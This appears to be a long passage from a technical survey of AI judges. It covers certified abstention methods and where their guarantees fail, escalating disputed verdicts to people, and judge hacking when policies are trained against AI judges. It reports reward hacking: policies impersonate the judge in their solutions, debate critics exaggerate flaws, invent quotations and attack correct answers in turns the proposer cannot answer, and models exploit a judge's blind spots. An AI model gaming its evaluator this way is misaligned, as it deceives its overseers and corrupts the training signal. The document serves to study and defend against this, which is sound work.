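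When the target was 85% agreement with people on chatbot conversations, the cascade ruled on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. On Auto-J, a harder set that allows ties, GPT-4 alone reached 63.2% agreement. The cascade could guarantee 80% agreement there, but for only 42.6% of cases.

Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators it imitates per case. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI fees as getting a single GPT-4 verdict on every conversation. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and coverage fell only to 60.9%, so the other four annotators added little coverage. Neither cost figure includes reviewing the 37% to 39% of cases on which the cascade withheld a verdict.

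People also tended to disagree more on cases where the cascade withheld a verdict. When three to five annotators judged a sample of the conversations, an average of 90.2% of them agreed with the majority on cases where the cascade gave a verdict, and 81.5% on cases where it withheld one. The models are now old, but the calibration procedure works with any judge.

### SCOPE and its average guarantee

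SCOPE also handles pairwise verdicts. It averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers and accepts the verdict if the average is far enough from 50%. To choose the cutoff, it scores the labelled cases that each possible cutoff would accept. With a 10% error limit, a right verdict scores −0.1 and a wrong one +0.9. SCOPE uses the loosest cutoff at which the scores total −1 or less.

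This rule needs only 10 accepted verdicts if none is wrong, or 20 if one is, compared with 29 and 46 for the binomial test. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. Badshah and colleagues claim that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most 10% on average over possible sets of labelled cases, so the rate may be higher with a particular set.

As stated, the theorem can't hold for every judge. Suppose a judge guesses at random and its confidence scores are meaningless. By luck, a few labelled sets will contain enough correct high-confidence verdicts to pass, and half of the judge's verdicts on new cases will then be wrong. With all other sets, the judge never gives a verdict, so its overall error rate among accepted verdicts is 50%. The proof treats a new case as interchangeable with the labelled cases, but the method fits the threshold to the labelled cases alone. The guarantee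 in *Trust or Escalate* still holds for this judge because it allows for unlucky labelled sets and limits how often they occur.

In practice, SCOPE's average error rate was very close to its target. With half of 2,000 pairs used for calibration, it was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four main judges on three sets of human preferences. With averages this close to the target, many individual runs must have exceeded it. For one specialised judge on MT-Bench, for example, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

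Coverage at the 10% limit ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%. The judge with the highest coverage hardly needed to withhold verdicts, because it was already right on 89.4% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the set closest to an arbiter's work, Qwen2.5-7B could rule on 2.3% of pairs and Qwen2.5-14B on 11.4%. Without a threshold, both were right only about 60% of the time. Withholding verdicts makes a weak judge safer, but the judge may then decide almost no cases.

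Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE covered 25% to 54% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 17% to 23% for *Trust or Escalate*. The comparison favours SCOPE because they gave the older method a confidence score with only three levels, and because the older method has a stronger guarantee.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A judge may be unsure only because it lacks a fact. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add a web search for such cases. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence falls below a first threshold, the system retrieves three search results and the judge decides again. If its confidence then falls below a second threshold, it abstains.

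For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the binomial bound limits the error rate with 95% confidence. But the system searches all pairs for the one with the highest coverage, and with 1,000 labelled cases there can be up to a million pairs. A Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee at a high price. These are the coverage figures for a 20% error limit, with Qwen3-8B judging answers that Qwen3-8B had written:

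| Question set | Memory only | With search, uncorrected | With search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The uncorrected thresholds kept the average error rate below the limit in every test. The correction is probably far too cautious here, since many of the million pairs accept almost the same cases, but a real guarantee still requires using the corrected figures or testing fewer thresholds. A 20% limit is also lenient. At 10%, even the uncorrected system ruled on only 4% of HotpotQA questions and 2% of Natural Questions.

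On HotpotQA, much of the improvement seems to come from the change of prompt rather than from the retrieved evidence, which Badshah and colleagues credit. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence raised coverage only from 5% to 7%, but giving it the search prompt with no search results raised coverage to 57%, compared with 74% when results were included. Search also left the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another.

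### Choosing among many answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that when a judge's probabilities are spread over ten or twenty candidate answers, its confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Their method first draws up a shortlist. For example, the shortlist holds three answers if people's preferred answer was among the judge's top three in at least 90% of the labelled cases, with a small correction for sample size. The judge then picks its top answer if that answer's lead over the others on the list passes a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

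If the shortlist misses the preferred answer at most 10% of the time, and the final choice from a shortlist that contains it is wrong at most 10% of the time, then agreement is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, with probability 1 − δ. This bound needs an extra assumption, because the shortlist's 90% figure is an average over all cases and might be lower on the cases where the judge rules. Li and colleagues assume that a larger lead doesn't make a miss more likely, and their data support this.

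With ten candidates, a target of 81% agreement with people and δ at 10%, GPT-OSS-120B ruled on 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset. It met the target in 95% to 97% of runs. Without a threshold, it agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of cases. Llama-3-8B ruled on 40% to 49% of cases. Cascades of two or three models raised coverage on summaries to between 74% and 81%.

A single-stage method based on *Trust or Escalate* did much worse, meeting the target in only 48% to 79% of runs. Li and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between confidence and accuracy, and Jin and colleagues also say the original guarantee depends on the two matching. But when the tests run in a fixed order, a poor confidence ranking should make the procedure stop early and reduce coverage, without breaking the guarantee. The single-stage method's agreement averaged as low as 74% in some conditions, so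 its implementation may differ from the procedure that the theory covers. The two-stage method may still be better, though perhaps by less than in these results.

### Where the guarantees fail

These guarantees all assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating SCOPE on RewardBench and using it on two sets that the judges found harder. With the error limit set at 10%, the actual error rate rose to between 15% and 20%. When they calibrated on the harder sets and used SCOPE on RewardBench, the error rate fell to between 3.5% and 6.7%, and the judge withheld verdicts it could safely have given. The guarantees can still hold under smaller changes. The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* met its targets in more than 90% of runs when the answers came from models absent from the labelled cases, though coverage at the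 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

A model that adapts to the judge can shift the mix of cases toward those the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about one kind of misleading argument, which appears in 1% of the labelled cases. The confidence threshold can still pass certification. If a model then learns to use the argument in 30% of its answers, the error rate will rise far above the certified limit while the judge remains confident. Labelling the model's current answers can restore the guarantee, but only until the model changes again.

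Random mistakes in the calibration labels make a judge look worse than it is. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, SCOPE became too strict. With Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, coverage fell from 54.8% to 2.2% and the true error rate from 9.9% to 2.2%. Labels that repeat the judge's own mistakes make it look better than it is. If a judge is wrong on 15% of accepted cases and the labels repeat two-thirds of those mistakes, it will appear to be wrong on only 5%.

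When another model writes the labels, there is a real risk that the labels and the judge's verdicts share errors. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a Qwen model produced the labels by comparing answers with a reference, and three of the four judges were also Qwen models. The reference answers limit the shared errors, but the guarantee is strictly about agreement with the labelling model.

A judge can also have an acceptable average error rate and still be unreliable on one group of cases. Suppose it accepts 900 routine patches with a 2% error rate and 100 patches to concurrent code with a 60% error rate. That makes 78 errors in 1,000 verdicts, or 7.8%, which passes a 10% limit even though most of the verdicts on concurrent code are wrong. Certifying each important group separately fixes this for the groups that somebody thought to define, but it requires more labels. For ten groups with a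 Bonferroni correction, each group needs at least 51 accepted verdicts, even if none of them is wrong.

Finally, a threshold can't catch confident mistakes, such as the panel's one-sided verdict on face masks in Xu's study. Reviewers who look only at withheld cases will miss these errors, but they can find some by regularly checking a random sample of accepted verdicts.

### What should happen to a withheld case

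The reason for the doubt should determine the next step. If the arbiter doesn't know whether the project allows empty lists, a quick search of the documentation may settle the question, but running the same judge again without new evidence is unlikely to help.

If the evidence is complete but hard to interpret, a stronger judge may help. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents a system that accepts confident verdicts from Jev, the decision model described earlier, and passes the rest to a stronger language model, whose verdict is final. When people reviewed 69 disputed JudgeBench items, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. On prose with no reference answer, however, every language model tested performed close to chance and was still confident. Escalating such a case costs more and still produces a guess, so the stronger judge needs its own threshold and the option to withhold a verdict.

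A case that no model can settle should go to a person, along with the crux, the evidence and the results of any checks. The person should not see the judge's preferred verdict at first, to limit confirmation bias.

When a withheld verdict would have served as a training reward, it is often safest to leave the case out of the update. If wrong answers receive a reward of zero, giving zero to these cases as well would teach the model to avoid correct work that is hard to judge. However, leaving them out will concentrate training on tasks that are easy to judge.

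The oversight process also needs a rule for whether a disputed patch is merged while it awaits a verdict. If the patch stays out by default, Model B can block any patch by making the dispute confusing enough, and if it goes in by default, Model A can use the same tactic to get a patch merged. For most code, keeping the patch out is safer because a merged fault is harder to undo than a delay. But if verdicts are often withheld in disputes involving one model, that is a reason to examine that model's arguments.

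Escalating a problem achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs of systems of several AI agents. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. These cases show that someone must be responsible for acting on a warning and have the power to stop or reverse the work, though a sample of only failed runs can't show how often flags work.

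### When reviewers are few or no better than the judge

Suppose an arbiter withholds its verdict on 400 of 1,000 daily disputes, and the company's engineers can review 100. Each review then takes an hour and also displaces the review of another case that may matter more. Chow's rule can account for this if the company raises the penalty for review until the number of withheld cases matches the number that the engineers can handle. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 lowers the confidence threshold for giving a verdict from 90% to 70%. The arbiter makes more mistakes, but the engineers spend their time on the cases where review helps most. If those extra mistakes are unacceptable, the company can instead leave disputes unresolved and merge fewer patches. Asking the same engineers to review all 400 will probably lead to the quick approvals that He and colleagues observed when the volume of code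 doubled.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, a review costs 1 + 10*e* in the first example, and the judge should rule when

$$10(1-p) < 1 + 10e, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.9 - e$$

The threshold falls to 75% if reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, and to 63% if they are wrong 27% of the time, as the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues were. If *e* reaches 40%, the threshold is 50%, and paying for review is never worthwhile because a calibrated judge choosing between two answers is always at least 50% confident in its choice. The relevant error rate is the reviewers' rate on withheld cases, which is probably higher than their average because those cases tend to be harder.

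In scalable oversight, a human reviewer may normally be no better able than the AI judge to decide a hard case. Sending the case to a person then adds delay and an appearance of safety without making the verdict more reliable. Better evidence can still help, such as a test that settles the disputed point or assessments from several experts working independently. Without such evidence, the verdict should be that nobody can tell, and the people responsible should choose an action they can reverse, such as keeping the existing code or trying a patch on a small part of the system.

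## Training models against a judge

A judge that checks finished work only accepts or rejects it, but when its verdicts serve as the reward in training, they also shape what the model produces next. If the few wrong answers that the judge accepts all include a confident claim to have checked the result, training makes that claim more common. The judge's earlier accuracy may then no longer hold, because it was measured on a different mix of answers from the one the model now gives.

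### The RLAIF loop

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback repeats the same few steps:

1. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to each task in a batch, often eight.
2. The judge reads each answer and gives a verdict, which the training program turns into a number, the reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the same task. The result is the answer's advantage.
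4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated policy answers a new batch. The judge usually stays frozen, so it has the same weaknesses throughout.

A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. If the judge accepts six of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. A false accept therefore has the most influence on hard tasks, where most of the policy's honest attempts fail.

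During judge hacking, the reward keeps rising while the policy's accuracy levels off or falls. The judge's verdicts also correlate less with the truth, so the judge's MCC falls. On a task without an answer key, researchers see only the rising reward, which looks like success. They therefore study the problem on tasks such as mathematics, where they can train the policy on the judge's verdicts and use the answer key only for measurement.

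*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a typical example in which a small Qwen model judged school mathematics. The judge's scores rose steeply, while the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for drifting away from the starting model, prevented the most severe hacking. Gradient regularisation, which favours regions where the reward changes gradually, also did this and gave better final accuracy.

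Judges already supply rewards for leading models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own rubric-guided judge in training, and that Kimi K3's judge ranks candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### Which errors training finds

Training can reinforce an error only if the policy sometimes makes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates in a measure called exposure:

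$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

A flaw earns an average of *N* × *p* × FPR rewards per training step, where *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of them that contain the flaw, and FPR is how often the judge accepts such answers. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second flaw, but the policy will probably exploit the more common one first.

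In the main experiments, policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first flaw they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false accept rate in only six. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the available flaws more often.

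Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in the starting policy, since only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. When they didn't, the policy exploited no flaw within 300 steps. Their result is good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, but it can't show how quickly an ordinary model would start hacking.

Some judge errors also spread further than others during training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions and found that when the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question. A preference for long answers, by contrast, carried over to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Errors that a model can exploit on any question are therefore much more dangerous than errors about individual facts.

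### A critic in training

In their 2026 debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

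The policy learned by playing against itself, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge read the solution and the criticism, then cast eight votes on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that went to her, and Bob's was the rest. After training, only Alice's first turn is needed, so the debate adds no compute when the model is in use.

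Without Bob, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and Alice's accuracy fell. Alice started adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The stability probably matters more than the small two-point gain, because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked without an answer key, and a developer relying on the judge alone could easily train past the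 best point.

The comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. For debate, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. The runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the lower learning rate, and slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking.

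An experiment with a weaker judge suggests that the arguments mattered too. The researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to under fifty words. Debate still outperformed the judge alone, and letting Alice reply to Bob improved both accuracy and the judge's MCC. The weakened judge with the reply produced almost the same policy accuracy as the normal judge without the reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, since its performance was already stable.

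The reward also overrode the players' instructions. When Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, and a model that had learned deceptive goals in earlier training might behave differently. After training, Bob was just as adversarial when prompted to be honest and confirm correct solutions as when prompted to attack.

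### Keeping the critic under control

In early experiments without a length limit, Bob himself exploited the judge's verbosity bias. His critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate as a result, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also restrict honest critics, who might need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limits, Bob used capital letters and bold text, and called minor points catastrophic flaws. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from Bob as long as Alice's solutions improve, comparing him to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Accepting it is reasonable if the judge can resist his bluffs, but a judge that can't will penalise good solutions.

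Several simpler methods didn't work. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than having it assess one at a time. This is a reason for caution about pairwise rewards, though an agentic judge like Kimi K3's may be harder to fool. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Keeping the critic frozen while Alice trained worked no better than having no critic.

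The researchers also used the answer key to train Bob to classify Alice's solutions. Bob learned to do this accurately when it was his only task, but was slow to learn to convince the judge that his classifications were right. The judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict. This could be one reason debate did not reach the accuracy achieved by training with the answer key.

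### A critic that won too often

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticised solutions to harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, ending between the results for the judge alone and for the answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

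The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it began by agreeing that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when a copy of the Qwen model was the judge.

The proposer improved even as its judge got worse, probably because training depends on relative rewards. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn four times as much on average. If the critic became persuasive enough to get every solution rejected, this signal would disappear, and the judge would be useless for ruling on individual answers.

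Design differences probably explain much of the contrast with the Google DeepMind results. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted, and always gave the critic the last word. The critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' two-turn version, so the length limit may have mattered more than turn order. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen policy could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems at the start, which left little to learn apart from persuasion.

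Both studies found the same main danger, that a critic with enough freedom learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for spurious objections or having both sides submit final statements at the same time. Meta-verification, the separate check on whether a reported flaw is real, might serve the same purpose. Wells and colleagues' results come from one random seed per setting, and they spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

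It is less clear whether the critic needs to train at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a frozen critic didn't help. Arcadia's main analysis covered only 28 questions, and selecting on one question at a time can't teach a policy a trick that works on every question. Long training gives a policy much more opportunity to learn how to beat a critic that never changes.

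### Judge quality or the capability gap

Developers can choose a better judge, but the gap between judge and policy will tend to grow as policies improve, so it matters which of the two drives hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on school mathematics problems, using twelve pairings of policy and judge. None of the judges saw the correct answers.

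The study measures hacking by the fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR<sub>0</sub> is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training, and FPR is the share it accepts later. For example, Qwen2.5-3B went from accepting 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting 86%, so *h* is 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. The table shows all seven judges paired with that policy, which got 33% of held-out problems right at the start.

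| Judge | AUROC before training | Fooled fraction late in training | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |

Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones tended to be fooled less. Across all twelve pairings, the rank correlation between this ability, measured by AUROC, and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone didn't explain the differences, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had very different fooled fractions.

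To compare this with the capability gap, Wang defined the gap as

$$\ln\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\text{AUROC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

where AUROC describes the judge and accuracy the policy. A larger value means that the judge is further ahead. Qwen2.5-3B had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and Qwen2.5-7B had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the gap set the pace, the judge with the bigger lead should have held out longer. Instead, the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

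This result favours judge quality as the explanation, but only weakly. The correlation between the fooled fraction and the gap between judge and policy was −0.30, and twelve pairings are too few to show that this differs from −0.69. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and the judges had to answer with a single word, without reasoning. The judge was at least as large as the policy in eleven pairings, and in the twelfth a smaller judge solved problems about as well as the policy. The study therefore hardly tests a judge that is clearly weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Kenton and colleagues saw faster hacking when they weakened their judge. Their result fits either explanation, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap.

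Training against a judge did not detectably improve accuracy on held-out problems in any of the twelve pairings, even with the best judge. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the answer key supplied the reward, so the judges were at least part of the reason it didn't improve in those pairings. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key.

Some of the errors that the strongest judge missed looked ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy got every step right except the last, where it added these numbers and got 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer with a score of 0.82.

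Letting the judge reason may help without removing the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training against reasoning judges, unlike non-reasoning ones, produced policies that a stronger "gold-standard" judge rated highly. However, the policies earned those ratings by learning to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses an AI judge. A high score from a second, stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy has improved.

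### What several judges can prevent

A policy that must satisfy several judges can't succeed by exploiting a weakness that only one of them has. Wang found some support for this by giving a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge. Those that had fooled the two stronger ones sometimes did, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. But no policy in that test had trained against a Qwen judge and the Llama judge at once, which would have rewarded it for finding errors they shared.

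Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help when a model picks the best-scoring of *K* candidate answers. Under standard assumptions about the errors, the judges overrate the chosen answer on average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each judge's errors and *n* is the panel's number of effective votes. Take σ as 1 point and *K* as 1,000. The limit is 3.7 points for one judge and 1.2 for nine judges with independent errors. Nine judges worth 2.18 effective votes, like Kohli's panel, bring it down only to 2.5. The formula covers a search among a fixed kind of answer, and training can change the answers until the measured σ and *n* no longer apply.

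Disagreement between judges can reveal an error that only some of them make, but not one they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and they had rated it accurately. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a test, a proof checker or human labels.

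When Yue and Vance trained models against a judge, voting did not remove a shared error. The models earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default threshold, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

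The strict judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously named correctly, even though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so it had not forgotten them.

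A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. Of the two models trained on it, one refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known, and the other refused 95%. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem. Developers could catch it before training by running the judge on answers they have verified and counting its rejections separately for each kind of question.

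### Withholding the reward

No published experiment appears to compare excluding uncertain verdicts from the training update with the obvious alternatives, so the case for excluding them is still theoretical.

Treating a judge's doubt as rejection can penalize correct answers. In one case, the judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict threshold required more than 0.98, so the answer scored 0, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Leaving such cases out would have avoided the penalty, but the model might then have learned less about when to abstain.

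*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives uncertain verdicts less weight without discarding them. One model writes the questions, answers them and judges the answers. The system multiplies each update by the question's quality score, the confidence in that score and the confidence in the verdict, with a minimum weight of 0.1. Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would give a weight of 0.36.

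In practice, low confidence would rarely reduce a weight that much. The method computes confidence from the spread of the model's token probabilities, divided by the largest possible spread over the vocabulary. With 150,000 possible tokens, a model split evenly between two of them still gets a confidence of 0.94. The reported gains are also implausibly large for such small models, so the paper is more useful as a design than as evidence that the weighting works.

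Another option is to send a comparison to a stronger judge during training only when the reward model is uncertain about it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this and left the other comparisons to a reward model that needs less compute. This worked better than sending the judge the same number of comparisons chosen at random, but it still requires a judge that can decide the hard cases.

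The reward can also reflect the judge's uncertainty, so that an answer rated 60% likely to be right gets a reward of 0.6. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using calibrated probabilities from their own company's judge as rewards. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards based on the answer key (76.9%), while random rewards added less than a percentage point. The judge had 26 billion parameters, so a strong model was supervising a weak one. When training used only problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were.

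All of these methods depend on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, and training can undermine that. The judge in Wang's study scored the faulty sum at 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 would have withheld the reward. But the policy would still have received a reward for any wrong answer that scored above 0.9, and further training would have made those answers more common.
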